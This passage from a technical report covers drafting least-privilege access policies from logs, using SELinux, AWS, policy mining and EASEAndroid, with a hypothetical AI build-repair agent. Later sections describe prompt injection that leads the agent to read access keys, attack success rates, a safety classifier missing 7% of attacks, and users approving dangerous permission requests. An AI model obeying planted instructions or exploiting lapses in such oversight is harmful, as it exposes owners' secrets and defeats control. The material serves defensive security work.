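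An administrator can turn on the check by setting `expand-check=1`. Joe Nall, whose question Smalley was answering, found that the check increased the time to install a trivial module from about 0.3 to about 14 seconds. In Red Hat's *Is it possible to add a 'neverallow' statement*, a failed check stops the installation with an error message that quotes the offending allow rule.

`neverallow` rules also have no effect on requests. Métrich (2023), in *"neverallow" rules seem to not be taken into account*, wanted to stop other processes from suspending fapolicyd, a security service that decides which programs may run. He loaded a `neverallow` rule without an error, but he could still suspend the service, which made the system hang. A developer replied that this was expected because SELinux uses such rules only to check a policy when the policy is built. AppArmor's deny rules and the forbid rules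 in Amazon's AgentCore do block requests while the system is running.

### Drafting a policy from permitted use

A tool can draft a narrower policy from a record of permitted requests by leaving out the permissions a program hasn't used. IAM Access Analyzer does this for Amazon's cloud, AWS. It reads CloudTrail, the log of calls to AWS services, and drafts a policy from the calls made by a particular role, which is an identity with its own permissions that a program can run under.

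AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this for AI agents, followed by a quarterly review to find permissions no longer in use. It warns against widening an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating whether the request was legitimate. It also recommends a permission boundary for every agent role. This upper limit still applies if somebody later edits the role's policy, so a careless draft can't give the agent more access than the boundary allows.

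A record of use contains much the same information as the log of a default-deny candidate with no allow rules, and nobody has to write a candidate first. However, the record can only help to narrow a policy. It lists only permitted requests, so it leaves out any request that the work needs but the current policy blocks.

A program may also have used a permission it didn't need. In the build-repair example, a policy drafted from a record of what the agent used in the fifty runs would rightly remove access to the other repositories and most of the home directory. But it would still let the agent read the access keys, because the agent read them once. That read was one of nine entries the owner had to judge in the denial log, but a record of use would list it among thousands of ordinary entries, and the drafted policy would allow it unless somebody objected.

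### Policy mining

The tools audit2allow and aa-logprof start from individual events, while policy mining looks for a compact set of rules that fits a whole log. The policy should allow the future legitimate requests of people and programs and little else, even when the log contains only part of what they legitimately do.

Most of the research uses attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which rules refer to properties of users and resources, such as a person's department or a file's type. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, by Xu and Stoller, includes a university example with three log entries: a lecturer adds a score to a course's gradebook, the lecturer reads scores in it, and a teaching assistant adds a score to it. Their program derives one rule from these entries, which lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook. The rule also lets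 the assistant read scores, although the log contains no such request. This was correct because the original policy had exactly this rule.

To choose among possible policies, Xu and Stoller give each one a cost. Let *L* be the set of permissions that appear in the log and *G* the set that the policy grants. In a slightly simplified notation,

cost = *size* + *w*ₒ × |*G* \ *L*| / *users* + *w*ᵤ × *blocked*

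- *size* is a weighted count of the elements in the rules. Short policies are easier to manage.
- |*G* \ *L*| is the number of permissions that the policy grants but the log doesn't contain, and *users* is the number of users.
- *blocked* is the share of log entries that the policy would deny.
- *w*ₒ and *w*ᵤ are weights that set how much the two kinds of deviation from the log count.

The formula uses the log in place of *N*, the permissions that the work needs, because nobody knows *N*. As a result, it counts a legitimate permission that nobody happened to use as a deviation, and it counts a request that nobody should have made, such as an attacker's, as something to allow. The smaller *w*ₒ is, the more the policy can generalise beyond the log.

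#### Exact and general rules

A small example with file paths shows what generalising can cost. Suppose the build-repair agent's registry settings are spread over several files and the home directory contains these eight files:

- `.registry/config.toml` and `.registry/mirrors.toml`, which the agent needs and has read during the observation period
- `.registry/proxy.toml`, which it needs only when the main connection fails, so it isn't in the log
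- `.registry/credentials.toml`, which holds a password for publishing packages and which repairs don't need
- `.registry/history.log`, `keys/deploy.key`, `keys/server.key` and `notes.txt`, which repairs don't need either.

| Rule | Files it allows | Needed files it denies | Unneeded files it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two logged files by name | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `.registry/*.toml` | 4 | 0 | 1 |
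| `.registry/*` | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| `**` (the whole home directory) | 8 | 0 | 5 |

The exact rule causes a false denial when the connection fails. Each general rule avoids this but grants at least one excess permission, and the one that looks most reasonable gives the agent the publishing password.

No method that uses only the log and the file names can reliably determine which files to allow, because `proxy.toml` and `credentials.toml` are in the same folder, have the same extension and are both absent from the log. A person who knows what the files are for can list the three needed files, or allow `.registry/*.toml` and add a deny rule for `credentials.toml`, which holds the passwords.

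#### Results by log completeness

Xu and Stoller tested their program on artificial logs generated from known policies. They defined a log's completeness as the share of the original policy's permissions that appear in the log at least once. They compared each mined policy with the original using semantic similarity, the number of permissions that both policies grant divided by the number that at least one grants. It is 1 if the policies grant the same permissions and 0 if they share none.

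| Log completeness | Similarity of the mined policies | Similarity if a policy granted only what is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 for the four handwritten policies, 0.99 for computer-generated ones | 1 |
| 80% | Above 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 60% | Above 0.85 (average 0.95) | 0.6 |

With a log that contained only 60% of the permissions, the program recovered most of the missing ones. When the log was at least 60% complete, permissions absent from the original policy made up less than 3% of what the mined policies granted. The mined policies left out permissions more often than they added them. Xu and Stoller consider this desirable for security, though under enforcement each omission could cause a false denial.

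These results are probably optimistic for real systems. The handwritten policies had only about six to eleven rules each, and the logs came from policies written in the same language as the mined rules, so a neat set of rules always existed. The program also sets *w*ₒ according to the log's completeness, which an owner doesn't know. A rough guess seems to be enough. In a test where the true completeness was 80%, guesses between 70% and 90% changed the similarity by at most 0.04.

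Semantic similarity also gives all permissions equal weight. In the file example, the rule `.registry/*.toml` exposes the password but would still score 0.75 (three files in common out of four), higher than the exact rule's 0.67.

#### Results on sparse logs

*The Next 700 Policy Miners* describes mining ABAC policies from four real logs, which Amazon had released for a competition in 2013. The logs contained only about 7% of all possible requests. This figure differs from completeness in Xu and Stoller's sense because most of the possible requests may be ones that nobody should be allowed to make.

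The researchers tested the mined policies on requests that the program had not learned from. The true positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the policy allows, was at least 40% for every log and reached 80% for some. The false positive rate, which is the share of illegitimate requests allowed, was below 5%, but the researchers had only considered policies that met this limit.

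The worst of these policies could block up to 60% of future legitimate requests if the owner enforced it unchanged. The paper presents this result as a saving because the administrator has at least 40% less to decide by hand. That is fair for a draft, but it also means the policy isn't ready to enforce.

A policy with a false positive rate below 5% can still grant many excess permissions. Suppose that 10,000 of a million possible requests are legitimate. A policy that wrongly allowed 5% of the other 990,000 would permit 49,500 illegitimate requests, almost five times the number of legitimate ones.

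Both studies could calculate error rates because the researchers had something to compare the mined policies with. *ABAC Lab* (2025), a collection of policies and tools for this research, also makes such a comparison possible. It generates logs from known rules, hides those rules from the mining program and then uses them to score the result. The owner of a working system can't score a draft this way, so somebody has to review it.

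### Human revision

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) still assumes that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy and that people have to revise the result. It takes this premise from earlier work by Guo and colleagues.

The people who know what access is appropriate often can't read the rules. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) addresses this with a system called LANTERN. A conventional mining program derives the rules, and a language model then describes them in plain English so that managers can check and correct them. Kumar and colleagues also point out that logs reflect old settings and undocumented manual changes. A mined policy can therefore turn past mistakes into official rules, and a manager may be the only person who notices.

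A readable summary makes review easier, but it can leave out important details. The rule `.registry/*.toml` might well be summarized as "the agent may read the registry settings", which sounds harmless, and a manager would probably approve it without learning about the password. A reviewer is more likely to catch the problem by looking at a list of existing files the rule matches, especially those that never appeared in the log.

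Restrictions that people write themselves also need checking. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati studied deny rules that people or language models wrote from prose descriptions of policies. They compared each rule with everything its policy grants, using the five public policies from ABAC Lab. Even among rules that restated an explicit restriction, of the form "only X may do Y", 16 of the 23 written by one of the two researchers blocked something the policy allows, as did 63 of the 109 written by three language models. Without this check, the sets of deny rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies grant.

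The usual cause was a restriction in one part of a description that didn't apply to permissions granted elsewhere. For example, a section on gradebooks might allow only lecturers to read them, while a section on department heads lets them read gradebooks too. A deny rule based on the first section would lock out the department heads.

The study assumes the policy's own grants are correct. If a system's permissions are already too wide, some of these conflicts might involve excess permissions that the deny rule was right to block, so a conflict is a reason to ask someone who knows the work. A `neverallow` rule reveals such a conflict when the policy is built, if the check is on. A deny rule applied to live requests reveals it only when somebody loses access, unless the owner has first compared the rule with the policy or run it in log-only mode.

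## Telling needed access from attacks and faults in the log

A good rule helps only if the program should have the access, and a log entry isn't enough to determine that. CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy*, a page from a Red Hat manual, describes an application that tries to read and write `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts. From this denial, audit2allow would draft a rule that grants the access. The manual warns that the administrator must first understand the application and decide whether it should have these permissions.

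### Four causes of the same entry

The application might have asked to write to the account list for at least four reasons:

- **A real need.** The application is a tool for adding users.
- **A programming fault.** The developer only wanted to look up a name but mistakenly opened the file for writing too.
- **A harmless habit.** A library tries to open every file for reading and writing, and settles for reading if that fails.
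- **An attack.** Someone has taken over the application and is trying to add an account.

All four could leave the same SELinux record, which contains the program, the file and the operation but not the reason. A tool that drafts rules from the record therefore treats all four alike, although they call for different responses.

| Cause | Suitable response | Effect of an allow rule |
|---|---|---|
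| Real need | Allow the access as narrowly as possible | The work can continue |
| Programming fault | Report the bug and keep the access blocked | The bug stays hidden and the program gains an excess permission |
| Harmless habit | Keep the access blocked and stop logging it | The program gains an excess permission |
| Attack | Investigate and keep the access blocked | The same attack works from then on |

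The USENIX slides *What is SELinux trying to tell me?* divide the causes of denials differently, into wrong labels, settings that SELinux hasn't been configured for, bugs in the policy or the application, and a compromised machine. The first two usually mean that the program needs the access, but the policy describes that need wrongly.

Some faults are recognisable. In an example from Fedora's documentation, the program for changing passwords tries to write to an unrelated file, `/root/test`. An analysis tool flags this as a possible leak, in which a program inherits access to a file that another program left open. If the program shouldn't need the file, the tool's recommended response is to report a bug and hide the denial instead of allowing the access. Fedora also lists permission to both write and execute the same type of file as a possible sign of a bug.

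Log-only mode is poor at distinguishing access a program needs from access it routinely requests but could do without, because the request succeeds in both cases. The owner can block the access on a test machine and see whether the program still works. This is practical for a few doubtful entries, but not for thousands.

### EASEAndroid

Phone makers have to sort denials from millions of devices that run the same policy, and the logs mix attacks with legitimate requests. *EASEAndroid* (Wang, Enck and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that sorts these denials and drafts rules from them. Wang's dissertation, *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies*, gives more detail.

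#### The logs and the starting examples

The researchers used 1.3 million audit logs that Samsung devices running Android 4.3 produced during 2014. The logs contained over 14 million denials. Removing duplicates and grouping similar requests left 3,530 access patterns. Each pattern combines a program, an object, their labels, the object's class and an operation.

The devices were enforcing their policy, so most of these requests failed. The exceptions came from some devices where a user or an attacker had gained full control and may have switched SELinux to permissive mode.

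EASEAndroid started with 17 attack patterns from nine known exploit kits, which are ready-made attack programs. It relied on the 5,094 allow rules in the existing policy in place of an equivalent list of harmless patterns. The policy also contained 59 neverallow rules.

#### How the labels spread

The system uses semi-supervised learning, which means that it learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It compares each unlabelled pattern with what it already knows in three ways:

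- **Neighbours.** If a known program makes a new request, EASEAndroid finds all the programs that make the same request. If enough of them are already labelled and nearly all have the same label, the new pattern gets that label too. The strict setting required ten known neighbours and 85% agreement. The method also works in reverse, labelling a new program by the familiar requests it makes.
- **Distance from rules.** EASEAndroid compares the pattern's two labels, object class and operation with those in existing rules. Similar items count as matches, so a request to append to a file is close to a rule about writing to it. A pattern very close to an allow rule counts as benign, and one very close to a neverallow rule as malicious.
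- **Co-occurrence.** Attacks often involve several steps, so a new pattern that regularly appears within ten minutes of known attack patterns probably belongs to an attack.

For co-occurrence, the system calculates

*c*ᵢⱼ = (times that *i* and *j* occur together) / (times that *i* occurs).

Suppose a new pattern *i* occurs 40 times, 36 of them together with a known attack step *j*. Then *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s occurrences that come with *j*, is 0.9, which is above the strict threshold of 0.85. If *j* occurs 4,000 times because many attacks use it, the reverse share *c*ⱼᵢ is only 0.009. EASEAndroid therefore uses *c*ᵢⱼ and takes a majority vote among the known patterns for which it is above the threshold.

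With strict thresholds, any one of the three methods can assign a label. With looser thresholds, at least two must agree and the third must not contradict them, and the researchers recommend that an analyst check the result. The system uses the new labels to find others, and repeats the process until the logs yield no more.

#### Results

With the full year's logs, EASEAndroid correctly labelled 2,182 patterns as malicious and 336 as benign. It mislabelled 106 and left 906 unlabelled. A simple tool that only matched patterns related to the original examples found 242 malicious patterns.

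The thresholds determine how much the system labels and how often it is wrong:

| Strict threshold | Patterns left unlabelled | "Malicious" labels that were wrong | "Benign" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8.8% | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| 85% (the main results) | 25.7% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| 95% | 37.7% | 2.7% | 0% |

Wrongly labelling a pattern benign is the more dangerous mistake, because it can lead to a rule that allows an attack. At the 85% setting, 34 of the 370 patterns labelled benign were attacks. All the errors at this setting came from the looser mode that requires an analyst's check.

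EASEAndroid drafted 51 allow rules from the 336 correctly labelled benign patterns and 280 neverallow rules from the malicious patterns. One of the allow rules covered nine patterns in which system programs read time-zone files. These files had the default label for everything under `/data`, so a rule from audit2allow would have given the programs access to every file with that label. EASEAndroid drafted a new label just for the time-zone files because they shared a folder.

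The malicious patterns fell into eight categories. The most common, at 24.0%, was direct access to device files, such as those for graphics and memory. Another 22.3% involved privileges for changing the ownership or access settings of files. Wang describes two kinds of attack as new because they targeted Android's access-control system itself. In one, programs tried to change the policy or switch it to permissive mode. In the other, untrusted apps tried to take on the labels of privileged programs, and some succeeded. This second attack was discovered because the methods gave conflicting results. Those based on neighbours and co-occurrence indicated an attack, but the stolen label made the request look close to an allow rule.

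A tool that allowed every pattern in these logs would have permitted at least 2,216 attack patterns (the 2,182 plus the 34 mislabelled ones), or 63% of all patterns. Attacks would probably make up a much smaller share of the denials logged for a new candidate policy in log-only mode. Samsung's policy already allowed most normal activity, so attacks were over-represented among its denials.

#### Limits

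The researchers judged the labels mainly by comparing them with a later, human-written version of the policy and by consulting experienced analysts. Wang reports that the later policy permits everything the 51 drafted rules allow. This supports the rules less than it seems to, because they came from patterns that had already passed a comparison with that policy.

The later policy may also have allowed too much access. In another study in the dissertation, Wang compared 1,356 rules from a major Android manufacturer with the access that 665 functional tests required. None of the tests needed 320 of the rules. Wang identified 210 patterns in the access these rules allowed as too permissive, and the manufacturer's engineers confirmed the findings and revised the policy.

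Mistakes can also spread when a tool uses its earlier labels to make new ones. In the analysis of the first two months, EASEAndroid wrongly labelled only four harmless patterns as malicious. It then used them to label others, and by the end of the year it had mislabelled 72. An attacker could exploit this by triggering a harmless pattern shortly before each attack, so that the two seem related. Wang suggests adding constraints or diluting such logs with logs from other devices.

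Most of the 906 unlabelled patterns were too rare to classify, appearing on fewer than five days in the year. A manual check suggested that some were isolated attacks. Attacks that use only permitted access don't appear in the log, because the devices log only denials. For example, if an attacker makes the build-repair agent put harmful code into its own repository, the candidate policy allows every step, so none of them is logged.

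Whether a request is malicious depends partly on who is judging it. Some owners deliberately take full control of their phones or use apps that alter game scores. The manufacturer may want to block the resulting requests, but they aren't necessarily attacks on the owner.

#### The comparison with SEPAL

*SEPAL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses the related problem of finding risky or unnecessary rules that manufacturers have added to Android's policy. The system learns from the allow and neverallow rules in the official Android source code, including the comments that developers wrote beside them. Its average accuracy on rules held back for testing was 98.5%, compared with 83.3% for a baseline based on EASEAndroid.

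This doesn't show that SEPAL would sort denials better. The test used policy rules, not logs, and the baseline left out co-occurrence, which requires logs. The test also used the 55% threshold, which Wang had called practically useless because of its errors. Stricter settings would have left many more rules unclassified, up to 63% for Android 6.

When Yu and colleagues manually checked 368 suspicious rules on a Huawei phone, they confirmed that 283 were unnecessary and found that 40 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms were rules that let the kernel do unusual but legitimate work, which SEPAL had seldom seen in its training data. EASEAndroid also had trouble with rare behaviour.

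### Attacks during the observation period

Samsung's enforced policy stopped many of the attacks that EASEAndroid learned from. In log-only mode, the same attacks would have gone through unless something else blocked them. O'Reilly's *Using and Administering SELinux* advises against permissive mode on a machine in a hostile environment. It recommends first moving the machine to a protected network, shutting down vulnerable services or restricting remote logins.

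These precautions also make the log less representative. A web server on a protected network may never receive the unusual requests that real visitors send, and a service that is shut down makes no requests. The owner may therefore discover some needed access only after enforcement begins.

A successful attack can do further damage if the owner then allows it in the policy. Suppose an attacker gets the build-repair agent to read the access keys during the observation period, and the owner mistakes the log entry for a real need and allows the read. The new policy then permits the attack permanently, and later reads of the keys are no longer logged as denials, so the owner gets no warning of them.

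An attacker can manipulate an AI agent without installing or taking over any software. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an error message, and the agent follows them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, lists prompt injection among four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The other three require no attacker, so a request for access the agent doesn't need isn't proof of an attack.

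Some agents follow planted instructions far more often than others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 planted attacks ten times each against several models. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, so the figures are only a rough guide to agents in use.

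Prompt injection is hard to recognise in an access log because the request comes from the usual program, with the usual label. EASEAndroid could use the source of a request as a clue because most of the attack patterns in the Samsung logs came from untrusted apps and command-line programs. If the same planted text reached ten agents that the system already considered benign, the neighbour method could label the resulting request benign too. To identify the cause, the owner would need a record of what the agent had read just before the request.

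### Frequency thresholds

A simple way to keep attacks out of a policy is to ignore rare requests. Suppose the build-repair agent's owner allows only requests that occur in at least three of fifty runs. In the original example, the agent read the registry settings in eight runs and the access keys in one, so this threshold correctly allows access to the settings and blocks access to the keys.

The threshold would fail if the connection to the registry dropped once and the agent needed a fallback settings file. That file would appear in only one run, so the threshold would exclude it. The threshold would also fail if an attacker planted instructions in an error message from a widely used library. If the agent encountered the message in twelve runs and obeyed each time, the keys would pass the threshold more easily than the registry settings.

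Raising the threshold excludes more needed access, and lowering it admits more attacks. No threshold works when the attack is more common than the needed access. Attacks can be common, as in the Samsung logs, where Wang found 62 programs and apps trying to exploit the same graphics weakness.

Counting the separate devices or users behind a request is better than counting log entries, since one attacker can easily repeat a request. It also avoids some of the distortion that occurs because SELinux suppresses repeated denials. But it doesn't help against an attack that spreads widely. Frequency is more useful for deciding which entries to examine first than for deciding which to allow.

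### Prohibitions that stay in force

The owner can also decide before the observation period that some requests must fail however often they occur. AppArmor's deny rules (in versions that enforce them in complain mode) and AgentCore's active forbid rules can block such requests, but SELinux's neverallow rules can't.

The files that Fedora treats as restricted are a reasonable starting point for deciding what to prohibit. They include SELinux's configuration, the file with the encrypted passwords, and users' keys for logging in to other machines. For the build-repair agent, the owner might prohibit reading the access keys and changing the agent's own policy. An attack on these resources would then fail during the observation period, and a mistaken allow rule couldn't override the prohibition.

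The list protects only against what somebody has thought of. EASEAndroid drafted 280 neverallow rules from a year of denials, but only 52 of them appeared in the later human-written policy. The researchers thought many of the other 228 needed further investigation, so they can't all be counted as oversights. A prohibition that depends on a program's label can also stop applying when the program acquires a different one, so a rule against untrusted apps would not cover the apps that took on privileged labels.

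A prohibition can also block access that the program needs, and the program may then stop before making other requests that the owner wanted to observe. Prohibitions are therefore best for resources where a successful attack would be much worse than an interruption.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", which are actions it never approves even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These are less exact than a rule that blocks a particular file, because a language model has to recognise the action first. In an adversarial test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, this classifier still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

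### Human review

Frequency thresholds and prohibitions leave many entries for a person to judge. In March 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's post from that month reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that people stop paying close attention over time.

Users rarely refuse requests, but the 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often they are wrong to approve. If 7% of the requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, the rate would be 93%. It could also be 93% if nearly all the requests were harmless, or if users approved most of them without reading. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests users should have refused.

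Anthropic tested how closely people read permission requests before it made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The test used 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of poor attention than the approval rate. However, the testers had less reason to be careful because they were working in a special environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative.

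The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may find a plan easier to judge because it shows the agent's goal, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

Unlike someone answering these requests, a log reviewer isn't in the middle of another task, can compare several runs and can look up what happened before an entry. But nothing is waiting for the reviewer's answer, and the log may contain thousands of entries. The fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to keep review sessions short, but log reviewers may not miss the same share of attacks.

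Schreuders's usability study, *Empowering end users to confine their own applications*, compared SELinux and AppArmor with a system that builds policies around an application's functions. People using the function-based system made policies that left significantly less exposure to risk and still let the applications work. The system's developers ran the study, but it supports the idea that people judge access better when they can relate it to a purpose.

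Automatic sorting can leave people fewer entries to read. Grouping duplicates reduced Samsung's 14 million denials to 3,530 patterns, and disagreement between EASEAndroid's methods exposed one of the new attacks. An owner could send a reviewer the entries on which such methods disagree and any that involve a sensitive resource. That list would include the access keys even if the agent had read them only once.

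## How long to observe before enforcing

Even a careful reviewer can judge only the requests that reached the log, so the owner also has to decide how long to keep logging. Official guides give quite different rules:

- The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source code, tells developers to end log-only mode for a new program "when no further denials appear" in test builds.
- For a whole device, the project's *Write SELinux policy* sets a time limit. It calls two weeks in permissive mode reasonable. By then developers should have dealt with most denials, and they should enforce the policy and treat the rest as bugs.
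- AWS looks for a sustained zero in the number of decisions a rule would change, but doesn't define "sustained". It does recommend "days or weeks" of real traffic, but only for choosing the threshold of a content filter.
- Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that suggests narrower permissions. By default it waits until it has 90 days of usage data, and it never uses more than the latest 90.

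The first and third rules depend on how quiet the log is, and the other two on the calendar.

### What a quiet log proves

Suppose the build-repair agent completes *n* runs without a single would-be denial. Let *p* be the unknown share of runs that would produce one. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

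(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

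| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Affected runs a day at that limit, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A policy with 300 clean runs could still interfere with 100 runs every day. That figure is a limit, not a forecast, and the true rate may be zero. False denials may also be rarer than would-be denials, since some of the logged requests serve no need.

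The clean runs must come after the last correction to the policy. If the owner writes an allow rule for every entry logged in fifty runs and then checks the new policy against those same runs, it will produce no denials, even if the next run would produce some.

Waiting for a stretch without denials is also misleading. Suppose that 2% of runs would produce a denial, each because of a different rare need, so that correcting one hardly changes the rate. An owner who keeps logging until 300 runs in a row have no denials will eventually succeed, after about 21,400 runs on average, or just over two days at 10,000 runs a day. The formula would then give an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate. Fixing the number of runs in advance and counting every denial in them is safer. One denial in *n* runs gives an upper limit of about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

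### Estimating the needs that haven't appeared yet

The zero-event limit leaves out everything logged before the last correction, while the Good-Turing estimate includes it. If many permissions appeared in only one run, there are probably others that didn't appear in any.

Let *T* be the number of runs and *Q* the number of permissions that appeared in exactly one of them. Removing any one run from the log would lose only the permissions that no other run used. Adding up these losses over all runs gives *Q*, because each of these permissions is counted exactly once. An average run therefore contributed *Q*/*T* permissions that the other runs hadn't, and the next run should contribute about as many new ones.

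The same result follows from probabilities. If a run uses permission *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

expected *Q* / *T* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*T* − 1)

expected new permissions in the next run = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*T*

The second sum has one more factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ) in each term, so on average *Q*/*T* is slightly too high.

Suppose the build-repair agent has completed 200 runs, and 12 of the permissions it needed were each used in only one run. The estimate is 12/200 = 0.06 new permissions in the next run, or about one every 17 runs. The share of runs that would fail can be lower. If the 12 permissions came from only three runs, a policy based on the other runs would have blocked a needed permission in three of the 200 runs, or 1.5%.

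I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing, which it compares to an ecologist's search for new species. Böhme used a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. He ran it on libjpeg-turbo, which processes images, and counted each distinct path through the code as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
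|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that only one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 0.000007 | 0.0000008 |
| Expected number of inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The time since the last discovery made the search look closer to finished after 12 hours than after 24. The Good-Turing estimate correctly showed that it was closer to finished after 24. Böhme found that a discovery rate based on the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. An owner who stops observing because the log has been quiet is relying on the same kind of measure.

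*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how the estimate can put an upper limit on the probability of an error that no test has triggered. An input that caused such an error would be something new, so the error can't be more likely than a new discovery. The same reasoning applies to a policy that allows every need in the log. It would wrongly deny a request only if the need behind it wasn't in the log, so in the example at most about 6% of runs should have a false denial.

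A low rate doesn't show how many needed permissions are still missing. Böhme estimates that number with another formula from ecology, which also uses the number of species seen exactly twice. If *D* permissions appeared in exactly two runs, roughly *Q*²/(2*D*) are still unseen. With *Q* = 12 and *D* = 6, the estimate is 12 unseen permissions, each of which the agent would need in about one run in 200. Böhme used a version of this formula to estimate that the fuzzer had found 78% of the reachable paths after 12 hours and 98% after 24.

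All this depends on counting permissions correctly. SELinux's permissive mode doesn't log repeated denials, so the owner has to empty SELinux's cache before each run. Otherwise, permissions used in many runs will count towards *Q*. The owner should also exclude requests that the work didn't need, such as the single read of the access keys, and count a rule that covers several files as one permission.

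### How much observation real systems needed

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, collected three months of logs from 11 roles in four AWS accounts. Their tool narrows an existing policy as far as it can while keeping the policy's structure and allowing every logged request. They gave the tool only the first part of each log and checked how many requests in the full log the resulting policy would allow.

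Policies based on the first 5% of the requests already allowed everything for six roles, and those based on the first half did so for all 11. One policy based on the first 10% would have allowed only 62% of the requests. In the slower cases, the program created resources or wrote data early in the log and deleted or moved them only later, so an owner who stopped early would have seen just the first phase of the work. The test also can't show needs that didn't come up during the three months.

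People's permission needs took longer to appear. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, studied 16 months of AWS logs from 38 users at a software company. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month, 63 in the last month, and 168 over the whole period. The higher total probably reflects some changes in people's jobs, but a month's log clearly missed much of what they did later.

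Sanders and Yue derived policies from observation periods of 7 to 60 days and tested them on what users did next. Longer periods generally led to fewer false denials but more excess permissions. On a combined score where 1 is perfect, 30 days did best with 0.9993, though 7 days reached 0.9963 and 60 days 0.9987. Any permission unused in the test period counts as excess, so a long observation period can lower the score even when the extra permission serves a real but rare need.

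How the rules generalised mattered more than how long the observation lasted. A simple method gave users only the permissions they had already used. After 120 days of observation, it allowed fewer of the needed requests than a program that looked for patterns in attributes did after 30.

Sanders and Yue left out automated accounts because those accounts made such consistent requests that accurate policies were easy to derive from the logs. A short observation period may therefore be enough for a fixed program with a steady workload. An AI agent that works out a new way to reach each goal may need a longer period, as people do.

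### Rare duties

Both the zero-event limit and the Good-Turing estimate assume that runs are independent and that future runs will come from the same mix of work. If 150 of the agent's 200 runs were retries of the same broken build, the log contains much less evidence than 200 separate repairs would provide. Böhme's fuzzer also broke the assumption, because it chose new inputs in the light of earlier results. His estimates were mostly accurate anyway, but one forecast put the share of code tested after 15 minutes at 71.7% when it turned out to be 83.3%. (An agent that reacts to denials can cause a similar bias once enforcement begins.)

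On a busy system, observing a representative mix of work is harder than observing enough runs. At 10,000 runs a day, the agents complete 300 runs in 43 minutes. But a clean result from a Tuesday morning is weak evidence about weekend maintenance, and even weaker evidence about year-end work.

If a job runs every 30 days and the observation period is a randomly placed 14 days, the chance of missing the job is 16/30, or 53%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

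| How often the duty comes up | Missed by 14 days | Missed by 30 days | Missed by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Every 91 days | 85% | 67% | 1% |
| Every 365 days | 96% | 92% | 75% |

A large number of runs doesn't make up for an observation period that misses a monthly job. Two weeks at 10,000 runs a day produce 140,000 runs, and if none of them logs a denial, the upper limit on the denial rate is about 0.002%. But if a job at the end of the month starts 5,000 runs that need an additional permission, those runs are 1.7% of the month's 300,000, almost 800 times the limit. With enforcement on, they would all fail on the same day.

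A rare duty can also be important while barely affecting the rate. The monthly job may be the one that pays the staff, but if it is a single run out of 300,000, the limit of 0.002% is still correct.

Recovery procedures are even harder to observe, because they may not run during any observation period. The build-repair agent reads `.registry/proxy.toml` only when its main connection fails, and a company may go for years without restoring a backup. If the policy leaves out a permission that the restoration needs, the owner will discover the omission during an emergency.

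### Finding rare needs without waiting

An owner who knows when a task runs can schedule the observation period to include it. For example, a fourteen-day period that covers the end of the month will include a job that runs then.

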